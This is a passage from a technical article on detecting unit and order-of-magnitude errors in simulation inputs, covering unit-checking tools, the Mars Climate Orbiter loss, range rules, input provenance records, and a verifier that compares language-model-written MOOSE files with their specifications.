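- a conversion from grams to micrograms that multiplied by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, making the result a trillion times too small
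- a contradiction in the units of some intermediate wind-speed values, which they reported to the developers
- an equation that mixed a temperature change in kelvin with one in degrees Celsius, which is harmless because the two are equal

The first is an order-of-magnitude error in widely used scientific code, but the solver probably did not detect the wrong exponent itself. CamFort treats a bare number inside a function as unitless, so it would flag a line that converts grams to micrograms whether the conversion factor was correct or inverted. A person checking the flagged line can then see that the factor is inverted.

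Danish and colleagues also measured how long CamFort takes to solve so many equations together. An artificial program of 664 lines took about 17 minutes to check as a single file. An equivalent program split into several files took less than 9 seconds, because CamFort solved each file separately and kept only a summary of its units. A real tsunami model of 2,706 lines took 41 seconds.

### Checking without annotations

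Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), whose shared libraries define standard messages for positions, speeds and forces. For *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017) spent three to four days recording the units of 246 items in these libraries. Their tool, Phriky-Units, carries these units through any program that uses the libraries, so programmers don't have to label the units themselves.

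Ore and colleagues ran a unit checker on 213 open-source robotics systems, with about 934,000 lines of code in total, and found unit inconsistencies in 11 percent of them. The code for one robot added metres to square metres when calculating the distance to its goal, and the developers fixed the error as soon as the researchers asked about it.

The tool marks a finding as high-confidence when it knows all the units involved. Of 46 such findings, 40 (87 percent) were real. Of the 171 low-confidence findings, only 64 (37 percent) were real, mostly because the code contained constants and variables whose units the tool could not work out. These percentages don't show how many errors the tool missed, because nobody knows how many the code contains.

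A later run of Phriky-Units covered 5.9 million lines of robotics code and found inconsistencies in 211 of 3,484 repositories, or 6 percent. It reported only high-confidence cases, which may partly explain why the rate was lower than the earlier survey's 11 percent. Three-quarters of the 357 inconsistencies were variables that held two different units at different times, which may indicate untidy code rather than a wrong result. Phriky-Units checks only dimensions, so neither survey shows how often programmers confuse millimetres with metres.

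SA4U, the tool behind the ArduPilot example, fills part of this gap. It takes units from the files that define a drone's radio messages and tracks the program's variables during a simulated flight. If a variable always stays at about 100 times the altitude in metres, the tool labels it as centimetres. Taylor and colleagues found 14 new errors in ArduPilot and PX4, another drone autopilot. Most were confusions between two reference frames, such as between an angle measured from the drone and one measured from a sensor. Two were confusions between units of the same dimension. In one of these, a satellite-navigation driver failed to convert milliseconds to microseconds, a thousandfold error.

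Learning units from a variable's values comes closer to testing magnitudes than anything else in the table. But it helps little with input parameters, because SA4U ignores variables that the program sets only once, and a typical input is set once, when the program reads it.

### Why a consistent program can have any magnitude

These gaps go beyond flaws in particular tools. Kennedy proved that a program with consistent units behaves the same way whichever units its user chooses, a property called dimensional invariance.

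Take a function f that accepts a length in any unit and returns a length in the same unit. Switching from metres to another unit multiplies every length by some factor k, so the result must grow by k as well:

f(kx) = k f(x)

Setting x = 1 gives f(k) = k f(1), so the function can only multiply its input by a fixed number, f(1). If the function returns an area instead, the same reasoning gives f(x) = f(1) x².

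Danish and colleagues show what goes wrong without this rule. Let f(x) = x + 2, with no unit on the 2. An input of 1 inch gives 3 inches, or 7.62 centimetres. The same input written as 2.54 centimetres gives 4.54 centimetres. The answer depends on the user's choice of unit, so a sound checker has to reject the function.

Applied to the copper bar, the rule says that any function that calculates a time from a length L and a diffusivity α, and works in every system of units, must have the form

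time = c L²/α

where c is a pure number. This is a strong result, because it would expose a program that forgot to square the length. But it leaves two things open. One is the value of α, since the formula is equally valid for 0.000111 and 111. The other is c, which is 1/π² for the decay time. A programmer who leaves out the π² gets a decay time of 90 seconds instead of 9, and the units still balance.

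Invariance also explains why the bar's decay time was correct when both inputs were in millimetre units. Changing units consistently does not change the physical answer.

A programmer can catch values that are too large by adding a rule that rejects any diffusivity above 0.01 m²/s. A unit library ensures that the comparison is valid, but somebody has to look up the limit in an external source.

### Inputs that a unit check cannot help with

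Some inputs have no unit to check. Soil moisture content, for example, is a ratio. If a user enters 12 for 12 percent when the program needs 0.12, the value is a hundred times too large, but a dimension check won't catch the error because 12 and 0.12 are both pure numbers. The same applies to efficiencies, porosities and the dimensionless numbers that engineers use to describe a flow.

Angles cause a related problem. A machine that vibrates 50 times a second has a frequency of 50 hertz and an angular frequency of 314 radians per second, which is 2π times as large. Both units reduce to 1/s, because a radian is one length divided by another. A factor of 2π is less than an order of magnitude, but many formulas square it. The stiffness of a spring is k = mω², where m is the mass and ω the angular frequency, so entering 50 instead of 314 makes the stiffness too low by a factor of 39.

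Phriky-Units deals with part of this problem by ignoring radians in multiplication but not allowing them to be added to anything else. A stricter checker could treat cycles and radians as separate units, but every formula that turns an angle into a distance would then need extra conversions.

Different quantities can also share a unit. Torque and work are both measured in newton metres, although one is a twisting force and the other an amount of energy. McKeever proposes storing the name of the quantity with its unit, so that a program cannot add torque to work. The name is lost when two quantities are multiplied, because the result is a new quantity, so the programmer has to put such formulas in functions that state which quantity they return.

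Input files are the largest gap in unit checking for simulations, because CamFort and F# check source code, while most physical inputs come from a separate file of plain numbers. When a program reads 2000 into a variable declared in ångströms per picosecond, the number takes on that unit. Similarly, if a programmer declares a variable in metres and sets it to a constant in the source code, CamFort accepts the number without adding any equation.

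A better design puts the unit in the file. Some libraries can read text such as "1 m/s" as a quantity, as McKeever and colleagues show for JS Quantities, a JavaScript library. The niobium script could then have contained "2000 m/s", and the program would have converted it to 20. The user could still write the wrong unit, but a number with its unit beside it is much easier to compare with a source.

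### The Mars Climate Orbiter

The best-known unit error passed through a file of this kind. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a $125 million spacecraft according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft, and a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory navigated it.

NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999; main passages reproduced in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's) traces the loss of the spacecraft to a unit error in a ground program called Small Forces. Each thruster firing slightly changed the spacecraft's path, and Small Forces recorded the impulse from each one in a file for the navigators. The specification required newton-seconds, but the file contained pound-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of the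 thrusters by that factor. The spacecraft reached Mars on the wrong path and broke up in the atmosphere.

A factor of 4.45 is less than an order of magnitude, but the case shows that units have to be checked where one program passes data to another. If Small Forces had used pounds consistently and the navigation software had used newtons consistently, checking each program separately would have found nothing. A dimension check on the file would also have passed, since pound-force seconds and newton-seconds are both a force multiplied by a time. Only a check that compared the units written to the file with the units the navigation software expected could have caught the mistake.

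The specification was correct here, unlike the earlier one that gave the wrong diffusivity for copper, so comparing the file with it would have caught the error. NASA (2009) later reported in a safety bulletin that verification and validation had failed to confirm that the software met its requirements. Several anomalies during the flight were also signs of the problem, but the operations team did not recognise them, partly because it did not fully understand the spacecraft's design and its groups communicated poorly.

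The spacecraft's onboard software produced a second set of numbers, correctly calculating the effect of the thrusters in metric units.

### Why scientists rarely use unit tools

Few scientific programmers use unit checkers. Of the 213 robotics systems that Ore and colleagues examined, none used a language with built-in units and only three used the main C++ unit library.

One reason is the amount of labelling. Orchard, Contrastin and colleagues (2020), in *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification*, found about one variable declaration for every ten lines of scientific Fortran, so a climate model with a million lines would need around 100,000 labels. Their tool, CamFort, lists a small set of variables for the user to label and infers the units of the rest, which cut the labelling by about 80 percent in a collection of small programs. If the same saving held for the climate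 model, somebody would still have to find the right units for about 20,000 variables. For the weather model, Danish and colleagues had to consult comments, textbooks and research papers to find them.

Language models could take over much of this reading. Phys, a 2018 successor to Phriky-Units, already guessed units from variable names, and a language model can also use the comments and the manual. A solver such as CamFort could then check whether the proposed units are consistent. It would catch units that contradict each other, but not a wrong unit that is consistent with the rest of the program.

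McKeever describes interviews in which scientists also complained that the libraries had clumsy syntax, slowed programs down, worked poorly with other software and required them to rewrite existing code. Tools that read comments before the program runs avoid most of these problems. Choosing a tool is also confusing. McKeever and colleagues cite a survey that found close to 300 active unit libraries for the 20 most popular programming languages, with no common standard.

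False alarms are harder to fix. Osprey produced 51 error reports on seven test programs. Six pointed to real errors, 14 were false alarms, and the other 31 were knock-on effects of other reports. For SA4U, Taylor and colleagues checked five randomly chosen files and found that 12 of the 32 reports were false.

Many warnings concern code that breaks the rules on purpose. In 2024, Canelas, Tabor and colleagues, in *Is it a Bug?*, examined 180 mismatches reported by Phys and found that only a minority were ordinary programming mistakes. A common example is a robot that steers by turning its two wheels at different speeds. The speed of each wheel should be

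v ± ωb/2

where v is the robot's forward speed, ω its turning rate and b the distance between the wheels. Programmers often leave out b/2 and simply add v and ω, which mixes metres per second with radians per second. Canelas and colleagues regard this as standard practice and want tools to ignore it, because irrelevant warnings teach developers to distrust the tool.

The warning is arguably worth keeping, perhaps at a lower priority, because leaving out b/2 is the same as setting it to 1 metre. For a robot with wheels 40 centimetres apart, the correct value is 0.2 metres, so the turning term is five times too large unless another part of the code compensates. The mismatch points to a missing input, like the placeholder of 1 Å in the crystal scripts. Ore and colleagues showed eight mismatches to ten robotics researchers, who judged them problematic in 56 percent of their answers and said "maybe"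 in 34 percent. One researcher said an example was fine if the radius was 1 but could otherwise lead to an error.

A more modest proposal, which McKeever and colleagues attribute to the computer scientist Kostadin Damevski, is to require units only where programs exchange data. Physicists could keep using electronvolts in their own code and chemists kilojoules per mole, but each group would declare its units when passing numbers to the other. This would leave many formulas unchecked, but it would require far fewer labels and would cover the kind of exchange that led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter.

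## Checking input files before the run

An input value can have the right unit and still be far too large or too small. A modeller can often find such a mistake without running the simulation, by checking that the value lies in a plausible range, tracing it to its source, or comparing the whole input file with the specification.

Most simulation programs already check an input file before they start, but mainly for errors in its form. According to MOOSE's documentation, MOOSE reports an error if a bracket or a required parameter is missing, if a value has the wrong type, or if an equation needs a material property that the file doesn't define. It also warns about parameter names it doesn't recognise. *Deploying Frontier Agentic Technology in MOOSEnger, a Multiphysics-Capable AI Assistant* (2026) describes an AI assistant that runs similar checks on the files it writes, then has MOOSE read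 each file without solving it. These checks catch many mistakes, but they would miss a molar mass of 12 kilograms per mole for carbon, which is 1,000 times too large.

### Ranges and rules between fields

The simplest check on size gives each input a lower and an upper limit. MOOSE's *InputParameters* system lets the developer of a component attach an expression that the user's value must satisfy. The developer can also state a unit, but only for the documentation. These limits tend to be loose, because the same diffusion component may model heat moving through copper in one project and methane moving through hydrogen in the next. Often the only safe limit is that the coefficient must be positive. Tighter limits have to come from someone who knows the specific case.

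Neykova and Groen (2025), in *Model input verification of large scale simulations*, built a toolset called FabGuard for writing such limits and applying them automatically. Most of their examples come from Flee, a simulation of people escaping a conflict. Flee reads a table of places and a table of the routes between them. In simplified form, the rules for two columns in the table of places are:

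```
location_type = Field(isin=["conflict_zone", "town", "camp"])
population    = Field(ge=0)
```

The first line lists the words that may appear in the column, and the second requires every population to be zero or more. FabGuard passes these rules to Pandera, a Python library for checking tables, and uses a similar library for settings files. When a rule fails, the report lists the rows and values that broke it.

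A rule can also link several fields or files. In Flee, a conflict zone must have a population above zero, and the countries in the list of border closures must appear in the table of places. Neykova and Groen also wrote rules for DFlee, which simulates evacuation from floods, and FACS, which simulates the spread of disease. In DFlee, no flood level may exceed a maximum given in the settings. In FACS, the setting for a partial closure of schools or shops must lie between 0 and 1, and the shares of the population in different groups must add up to 1.

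The FACS rules can catch errors that unit checking misses, because they also work on numbers without units. A share of 12 percent entered as 12 exceeds the upper limit of 1. A share of half a percent entered as 0.5 is also a hundred times too large but stays within the limits. The rule that the shares must add up to 1 catches this error.

These checks take little time. FabGuard applied Flee's 23 rules to 300 input files, about 12,000 lines in total, in 140 seconds on one personal computer. The running time depended mostly on the number of files and hardly at all on their length.

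### How wide ranges let errors through

True values of a physical input often span several powers of ten, and the range has to be wide enough for all of them. Suppose it covers w decades, where a decade is a factor of ten, and the true values lie evenly across it on a logarithmic scale. An error of m decades multiplies the true value by 10^m. The wrong value leaves the range only if the true value was in the top m decades, so the check catches the error with probability

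P = m/w

as long as m is no larger than w. It catches every larger error. The same formula applies to errors that make the value too small, with the bottom m decades in place of the top.

| Width of the range | Tenfold errors caught | Thousandfold errors caught | Millionfold errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 decades | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 decades | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| 6 decades | 17% | 50% | 100% |
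| 10 decades | 10% | 30% | 60% |

A six-decade range therefore misses half of all thousandfold errors and five out of six tenfold ones. These fractions use the simplifying assumption that true values are spread evenly across the six decades on a log scale. If most true values sit near the middle, nearly every error smaller than a thousandfold will pass.

Range checks work much better for some inputs than for others. The molar masses of gases run from 0.002 kilograms per mole for hydrogen to about 0.35 for uranium hexafluoride, a little over two orders of magnitude. A range of that width rejects any thousandfold error, including the value of 12 entered for carbon in the graphene study. Range checks are much less effective for the pre-exponential factor of a chemical reaction, which varies enormously from one reaction to another. If the allowed range spanned ten orders of magnitude, the check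 would miss 83 percent of errors as large as the 53-fold correction to the deposition constant.

A rule that links two fields can narrow the allowed range. If the file lists the material as copper, the rule can require a diffusivity between 0.0001 and 0.00013 m²/s, which catches a tenfold error in either direction. But somebody has to look up limits for every material, and can enter a wrong limit as easily as a wrong input.

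FabGuard can also derive minimum and maximum values from existing files. This saves work and helps catch later changes, but it cannot show that the original values were right. If a file already gives copper a diffusivity of 111, the derived range will include 111. The limits are an external reference only if they come from somewhere other than the file under test.

### Real values that look wrong

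A narrow range can reject a correct value. Thermal diffusivity limits of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ m²/s would suit a heat solver for most common solids, but high-quality diamond has a diffusivity of about 0.0012 m²/s. A user who trusts the check might wrongly change it to 0.00012.

Neykova and Groen's rule for Flee required every conflict zone to have a population above zero, since people have to live somewhere before they can flee from it. But real data included zones with a population of zero, because everyone had already left. They kept the data and changed the model's assumptions, and they warn against the common habit of cleaning data until it fits the model.

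It helps to separate impossible values from unusual ones. A negative diffusivity or a population share above 1 should stop the run. A value that is possible but outside the usual range should produce a warning, which the user can override by recording a reason and a source.

### Letting a language model write the rules

Writing rules takes programming skill that many modellers lack, so Neykova and Groen tested whether a language model could do it. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, Flee's input files, an explanation of the simulation and instructions for using Pandera. Flee's developers had already written 23 rules by hand. By Neykova and Groen's count, Claude recovered 22 of them:

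- 17 matched the developers' versions.
- Two corrected a mistake. The developers had allowed any coordinate between −180 and 180, for instance, although latitude stops at 90.
- Two were stricter than the originals.
- One was weaker.

The count of 17 matches seems high, because it appears to include two incomplete lists. Claude's rule for border closures allowed two types, while the developers' rule allowed five, so Claude's would reject correct files. Neykova and Groen attribute this kind of mistake to sample data that lacked some valid types. A newer model would probably write better rules, but it would still need a source for the missing types.

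An advantage of the weaker rule was that it allowed a population of zero anywhere, so it would have accepted the empty conflict zones that the developers' rule rejected.

In a second test, Claude received 13 rules described in words and wrote 11 correctly at the first attempt. Reviewers can easily miss a mistake in such rules. In one published example, Neykova and Groen describe Claude's translation of the rule for population shares as accurate, but it adds up each row of the table, whereas the developers' rule adds up each column. A table that passes one version will usually fail the other.

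Hand-written rules can contain similar mistakes. In the preprint of the same paper, Neykova and Groen (2024) include one that flags a border closure only if both country names are unknown, so a closure with one misspelt name passes the check. Rules are code, so somebody needs to test them on files with known mistakes. Claude produced its rules in less than an hour, but checking them took several hours.

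### Tracing each value to a source

A range check can only show that a value is plausible for some material, so checking that it is right for the material being simulated requires a source. NASA's standard for models and simulations (2024) defines input pedigree as a record of the data from their source, through every stage of transmission, storage and processing, to the form the simulation uses. The NASA handbook separately considers an input's source, the quality of that source, the number and variety of sources, and the form in which the modeller used the input. The form matters most for order-of-magnitude errors, because they are often introduced while values from a good source are being transferred to the input file.

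A useful record contains the value, its unit, the conditions under which it holds and a citation. It should also show the number as it appears in the source. For a simulation of 3D-printed copper, the record might be:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Value in the input file | 0.00010897 |
| Unit the program expects | m²/s |
| Value in the source | 108.97 mm²/s |
| Conversion | Multiply by 10⁻⁶ |
| Conditions | Freshly 3D-printed copper, no heat treatment |
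| Citation | NETZSCH, *Thermal Diffusivity of Metals as a Function of Grain Size*, with the page or table |

Anyone can now redo the conversion in a few seconds. If the first row contained 108.97, the mistake would be obvious from the record alone.

For copper the conditions change the value by only a few percent, but for other inputs they can change it by an order of magnitude or more. Pure glycerol is roughly 800 times as viscous at 0 °C as at 100 °C, so a record that gives its viscosity without a temperature is nearly useless, even if the citation is genuine.

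When a language model supplies a citation for an input value, someone has to open the cited work and find the number there. The model generates the citation in much the same way as the number, so the citation doesn't independently support the number until that check is done. A plausible label is not enough, as shown by the models that were labelled as using Turner's smoke coefficients but used Briggs's. Both versions of the graphene model cite the same paper for conflicting activation energies, and opening it would show which value it contains, if either.

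The reader also has to check the column heading, because many printed tables put a power of ten there to save space. Under the heading "α × 10⁶ (m²/s)", an entry of 111 means that α is 111 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s. A person in a hurry, or a program that extracts only the cell, may copy 111 and make the same millionfold mistake as in the copper bar.

The record should identify the inputs that have no source, so that a later user of the graphene model knows not to treat its deposition constant as a measurement.

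A large simulation may have hundreds of inputs, and tracing them all takes time. It makes sense to trace them in order of logarithmic sensitivity, starting with the inputs that most affect the result.

### Comparing the file with the specification

A well-sourced value can still be in the wrong place or missing from the file. One of the graphene runs used the inlet level of methane where it should have used the local level. Finding mistakes like this requires comparing the whole file with the specification.

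Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, automated this comparison for MOOSE. Their program, which they call a verifier, needs neither a simulation run nor the opinion of a language model. It relies on the way MOOSE files work. The user doesn't type an equation but lists components, each of which adds a known term. The heat equation for the copper bar can be written as

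ρc ∂T/∂t = k ∂²T/∂x²

where ρ is the density, c the specific heat and k the thermal conductivity, so that the diffusivity is k/(ρc). One MOOSE component adds the left side and another adds the right. The verifier works in four steps:

1. It looks up each component in a table and rebuilds the equations, taking the coefficients from the part of the file that describes the materials. It also collects the boundary conditions, the starting values, the size of the region and the time span.
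2. It puts the result in a standard form, so that harmless differences disappear. Two conduction terms with conductivities of 100 and 300 become one term with 400, for example.
3. It pairs each item with its counterpart in the specification, which is in the same form.
4. It marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. Numbers have to agree to within one part in a million.

"Unresolved" means that the verifier could not determine whether an item is correct, perhaps because its table lacks a component or because the value is hidden in a formula. The verifier never accepts such an item as correct.

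One of its reports covered a file by GPT-5.4 that set a diffusion coefficient to 1 instead of 30. The 1 looks like another placeholder. In the same report, the verifier marked a heat-transfer coefficient that should have been 50 as unresolved, because its table did not cover that type of boundary.

To test the verifier, Song and colleagues planted 1,313 mistakes in correct files, a technique that can also be used to grade a set of tests. The verifier flagged 1,286 of the mistakes, left nine unresolved, and had no equation to rebuild for the other 18, which were deletions. It accepted none of the mistakes, and it accepted all 962 files that the researchers had rewritten without changing the physics. A simpler program that compared the files component by component would have raised false alarms on 742 of those 962.

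The planted coefficient errors were only twofold, but the result still holds for larger errors because the verifier applies the same tolerance to mismatches of any size.

### How often a running file breaks the specification

Song and colleagues then used the verifier to grade files written by language models. They assembled MooseBench, a set of 220 simulation requests in plain technical language, each with an expert-written reference file. The requests cover heat conduction, flow through porous rock, the deformation of solids and similar problems. Each model had one attempt per request.

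| Model | Files that ran, out of 220 | Running files that broke the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 (41%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 (59%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 (60%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 143 | 97 (68%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 133 | 40 (30%) |

The last two models first wrote down their interpretation of the request and then produced the file from it. This evidently did not guarantee a correct file. However, Song and colleagues ran the GPT models with reasoning switched off, so the table probably understates what these models can do in normal use.

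To test whether the violations affected the results, the researchers ran the files that the first three models had written for 98 of the requests and compared the solutions with the experts'. Of the 63 violating files that allowed a comparison, 56 gave solutions that differed from the experts' by more than 1 percent, compared with 6 of the 48 files that satisfied every check. The error from a typical violating file was about twice the size of the correct solution.

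One file that violated a check still gave the right answer. It set a diffusivity through a parameter that MOOSE ignores, but nothing in that problem varied from place to place, so the diffusivity had no effect. Two of the files that passed every check gave answers that were off by about 100 percent because their grids were too coarse to resolve a thin reacting layer. The verifier does not check the grid, so a modeller still needs the convergence test.

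An AI judge can make the same comparison, but less dependably. *MOOSEnger* (2026) reports a trial in which all ten generated files were assessed as matching the request, but two did not produce a solution. One of the two had function names where MOOSE needed numbers.

### Wrong numbers and wrong equations

A violation can be a wrong number, a wrong equation or both. Of the 180 violating files from the first three models, 104 had at least one wrong coefficient, 30 had a missing, extra or otherwise wrong term, and 83 had a boundary condition that was wrong in type or value. These categories overlap because one file can contain several mistakes.

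Wrong coefficients were therefore more than three times as common as wrong terms. The requests describe the coefficients, and the instructions required these three models to copy every stated value and never substitute 1.0. Many of the errors must have arisen between reading the request and writing the file, so a better handbook or a better memory for constants would not have prevented them.

Coefficients were wrong in 46 of GPT-5.4's 66 violating files and 18 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 59. Claude's files more often had wrong boundary conditions. Song and colleagues do not sort the wrong coefficients by size, so the 104 files include sign errors and small discrepancies as well as order-of-magnitude errors.

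The verifier also flags a file that uses a different system of units from the specification. For example, it would flag the copper bar with both its length and its diffusivity in millimetre units, even though the decay time is correct. This is a false alarm about the physics, but a modeller would probably still want to know about the mismatch.

Comparing the input file with the specification cannot catch errors in values that the specification leaves open, which a model has to supply itself. If a request does not give the lattice constant of niobium, for example, there is nothing to compare with a placeholder of 1 Å.

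The method depends on reading the equations from the file. Song and colleagues expect it to carry over to frameworks such as FEniCS and FiPy, which also build equations from visible terms. OpenFOAM does not expose its equations in this form and would need a different approach.

### When the specification is wrong

In MooseBench an expert supplies the correct specification, but in ordinary use the user may supply only a request in words. A model then has to turn the request into a list of terms and values, and it can misread the request. If the model's specification wrongly gives copper a diffusivity of 111 m²/s and the file correctly contains 0.000111, the verifier reports that the value should be 111, and a model that follows the report will break a correct file.

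Song and colleagues measured this effect by giving models one chance to repair their own files. Some received the verifier's report, and others received only an instruction to review the file. The researchers scored the results against the expert's specification, with 1 as a perfect match:

| Model | Before repair | Own specification: self-review | Own specification: report | Expert specification: self-review | Expert specification: report |
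|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.620 | 0.625 | 0.607 | 0.754 | 0.789 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.759 | 0.763 | 0.715 | 0.823 | 0.841 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.798 | 0.816 | 0.840 | 0.886 | 0.911 |

The report helped all four models more than self-review did when it used the expert's specification, but when it used the model's own specification, three of them did worse than if they had changed nothing. GPT-5.4's score fell in 54 cases. In 30 of these, the report listed a mismatch with the faulty specification, the model removed the mismatch, and the repaired file then contained new mistakes. Self-review led to this sequence in only two cases.

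Running the repaired files would not have revealed the damage. More of GPT-5.4's files ran after the report than after self-review (143 versus 138), but their average score was lower.

Experts also write faulty specifications. Song and colleagues had to correct the signs of 38 reaction terms in 34 of their own reference files. The errors made substances grow when they should have decayed, or decay when they should have grown.

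A reported violation is therefore best treated as a mismatch between two documents, either of which may be wrong. Checking the source record before editing the file can show which number to keep.

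## Estimating the answer by hand

When a specification and an input file contain the same wrong value, comparing them won't reveal the error. A rough calculation on paper still can, because it predicts the output without using the program or its input file. Even an estimate that is only good to a factor of two will expose an input that makes the output a thousand times too large.

### Characteristic scales

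The quickest estimates combine a few inputs into a characteristic scale, which is a typical time, length or energy for the problem.

The diffusion time, L²/D, is roughly how long heat or a substance takes to spread over a distance L, where D is the diffusivity. For the copper bar it is 90 seconds, about ten times the exact decay time, because it leaves out the factor of π². A characteristic scale can therefore be off by a factor of ten even when every input is right, but this estimate is still accurate enough to expose the millionfold typing error.

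The travel time, L/U, is how long something moving at speed U takes to cover the distance L. Gas entering the graphene reactor at 3.45 metres per second would cross the 60-centimetre tube in about 0.17 seconds at that speed. It actually takes about half as long, because the gas expands and speeds up in the furnace. A user who forgot that gas expands at low pressure would enter 0.0036 metres per second and calculate a travel time of nearly three minutes.

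The thermal energy, kT, is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature, about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. Atoms in a hot material have an average kinetic energy of 3/2 kT, so a modeller can convert any energy per atom into a temperature. The niobium projectile that AI models launched a hundred times too fast carries about 19,000 electronvolts per atom. That corresponds to 150 million kelvin, about ten times the temperature at the centre of the Sun. At the intended speed, the equivalent temperature is 15,000 kelvin.

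### The reactor's inlet velocity

Some hand calculations are accurate enough to catch errors much smaller than tenfold. For example, the inlet velocity of the graphene reactor follows from the gas supply, pressure, temperature and tube width.

Gas suppliers and laboratories measure flow in standard cubic centimetres per minute, the volume that each minute's gas would fill under standard conditions. NIST's *Pressure and Gas Flow Unit Conversions* (2009) uses 101,325 pascals and 0 °C (273.15 kelvin) for these conditions. The reactor in Chiang and He's study receives 80 units of argon, 20 of hydrogen and 0.5 of methane, 100.5 in total. The gas enters at 300 kelvin and 106.6 pascals, about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure.

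1. The lower pressure expands the gas by a factor of 101,325/106.6, or about 950.
2. The higher temperature expands it by a further 300/273.15, or 1.098.
3. The actual flow is 100.5 × 950 × 1.098, or about 104,900 cubic centimetres per minute. This is 1,748 per second.
4. The tube is 2.54 centimetres wide, so its cross-section is π × 1.27², or 5.07 square centimetres.
5. Dividing the flow by the area gives 345 centimetres per second, or 3.45 metres per second.

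GPT entered a speed of 14.6 metres per second, which was wrong by a factor of about four. The test at that stage checked how the speed varied across the tube but not how large it was. Although the error was less than an order of magnitude, it remained for thirteen more prompts and affected three stages of the model.

Chiang and He don't explain where 14.6 came from, but GPT probably used the furnace temperature for gas that had not yet reached the furnace. The 14.6 figure is 4.23 times 3.45, and the furnace temperature, 1,273 kelvin, is 4.24 times the inlet temperature, 300 kelvin. Repeating the calculation with 1,273 kelvin in step 2 gives 14.6 metres per second.

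Other slips in the same calculation leave different ratios:

| Slip | Resulting speed | Compared with 3.45 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the pressure correction | 0.0036 m/s | 950 times too low |
| Entering 800 millitorr as 800 pascals | 0.46 m/s | 7.5 times too low |
| Using the tube's diameter as its radius | 0.86 m/s | 4 times too low |
| Using the tube's radius as its diameter | 13.8 m/s | 4 times too high |
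| Using the furnace temperature at the inlet | 14.6 m/s | 4.2 times too high |

The wrong inlet speed, 14.6 metres per second, was also easy to believe because it is the correct average speed a little further along, in the furnace. A reviewer thinking of a typical furnace speed might have approved it. But an inlet speed of 14.6 would raise the average in the furnace to 62 metres per second. In the corrected model, the speed in the furnace peaks at roughly 27 metres per second, which is reasonable for an average of 14.6 because gas in a tube moves fastest near the middle.

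### The Buckingham pi theorem

A simulation may have dozens of inputs, but its behaviour depends on fewer independent numbers. The Buckingham pi theorem reduces a relationship between n physical variables, described using k fundamental dimensions, to one between n − k dimensionless groups. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Buckingham Pi Theorem in Dimensional Analysis* traces the method to Lord Rayleigh in 1877. The theorem is named after Edgar Buckingham, who published his paper in 1914, although Vaschy and Riabouchinsky had published versions earlier.

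Take a fluid flowing through a pipe. Its density ρ, speed U and viscosity μ matter, and so does the pipe's diameter d. These four variables contain three dimensions (mass, length and time), so there is one group. To find it, write the group as ρᵃUᵇdᶜ/μ and require every dimension to cancel:

- mass: a − 1 = 0, so a = 1
- time: −b + 1 = 0, so b = 1
- length: −3a + b + c + 1 = 0, so c = 1

The Reynolds number is Re = ρUd/μ. A thin pipe of water and a wide pipe of oil with the same Reynolds number have the same pattern of flow.

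The three variables for the copper bar (time, length and diffusivity) involve two dimensions, so they form only one dimensionless group, αt/L². This is the rescaled time that made the right and wrong temperature curves identical. An input error changes the physics only if it changes a dimensionless group.

The theorem doesn't determine which variables belong on the list. If a modeller leaves out an important one, the remaining groups will look complete but lead to a wrong conclusion. MIT OpenCourseWare therefore makes choosing the variables the first step and comparing the result with experimental data the last.

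### Three numbers for the reactor

Dimensionless numbers are useful for checking inputs because engineers know what many of the values mean. Most are also ratios of two competing effects, so a large input error can make the wrong effect appear larger.

| Number | What it compares | Value in the reactor | Example of an input error | Value with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds | A fluid's momentum with its viscosity | 5 | Molar mass of the gas in grams per mole | 5,000 |
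| Knudsen | The distance between molecular collisions with the tube's width | 0.01 | Pressure of 0.8 torr entered as 0.8 pascals | 1.5 |
| Damköhler | The speed of a reaction with the speed of transport | 0.00015 | Diffusivity at room temperature and atmospheric pressure | 2 |

The Reynolds number calculation needs the gas density, which is 0.00138 kg/m³ at the inlet for a mixture with an average molar mass of 0.032 kg/mol. Engineering ToolBox's *Gases* puts argon's viscosity near 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ Pa·s at this temperature. The Reynolds number is then 0.00138 × 3.45 × 0.0254 / 0.000023, or about 5. Pipe flow usually stays smooth up to a Reynolds number of about 2,000. A molar mass a thousand times too large would raise the number to about 5,000 and wrongly suggest turbulence, but the wrong inlet velocity would raise it only to 23.

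Chiang and He report a Reynolds number of about 45, which doesn't follow from their inputs. The hydrogen in the mixture can't explain the gap, since even pure hydrogen's lower viscosity would bring the number only to 14. The calculation may have mixed hot and cold values again, because combining the peak furnace speed of 27 metres per second with the density and viscosity of the cold gas gives 42. The discrepancy doesn't affect their conclusion, because the flow is smooth at both 5 and 45. A modeller can catch an error like this by recalculating the number, but not by checking only that it is below 2,000.

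The Knudsen number is the average distance a molecule travels between collisions divided by the tube's width. In ordinary air that distance is about 68 nanometres, and it is proportional to temperature and inversely proportional to pressure. The furnace gas is about 4.3 times hotter than ordinary air and at 1/950 of the pressure, so the distance is about 0.28 millimetres. This gives a Knudsen number of 0.011, close to the 0.009 that Chiang and He report.

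The usual equations of fluid flow still work at this value, though it is near the point where they need a correction at the walls. Entering the pressure in torr instead of pascals would raise the number to 1.5. Molecules would then collide with the walls about as often as with each other, and a fluid solver would be the wrong program.

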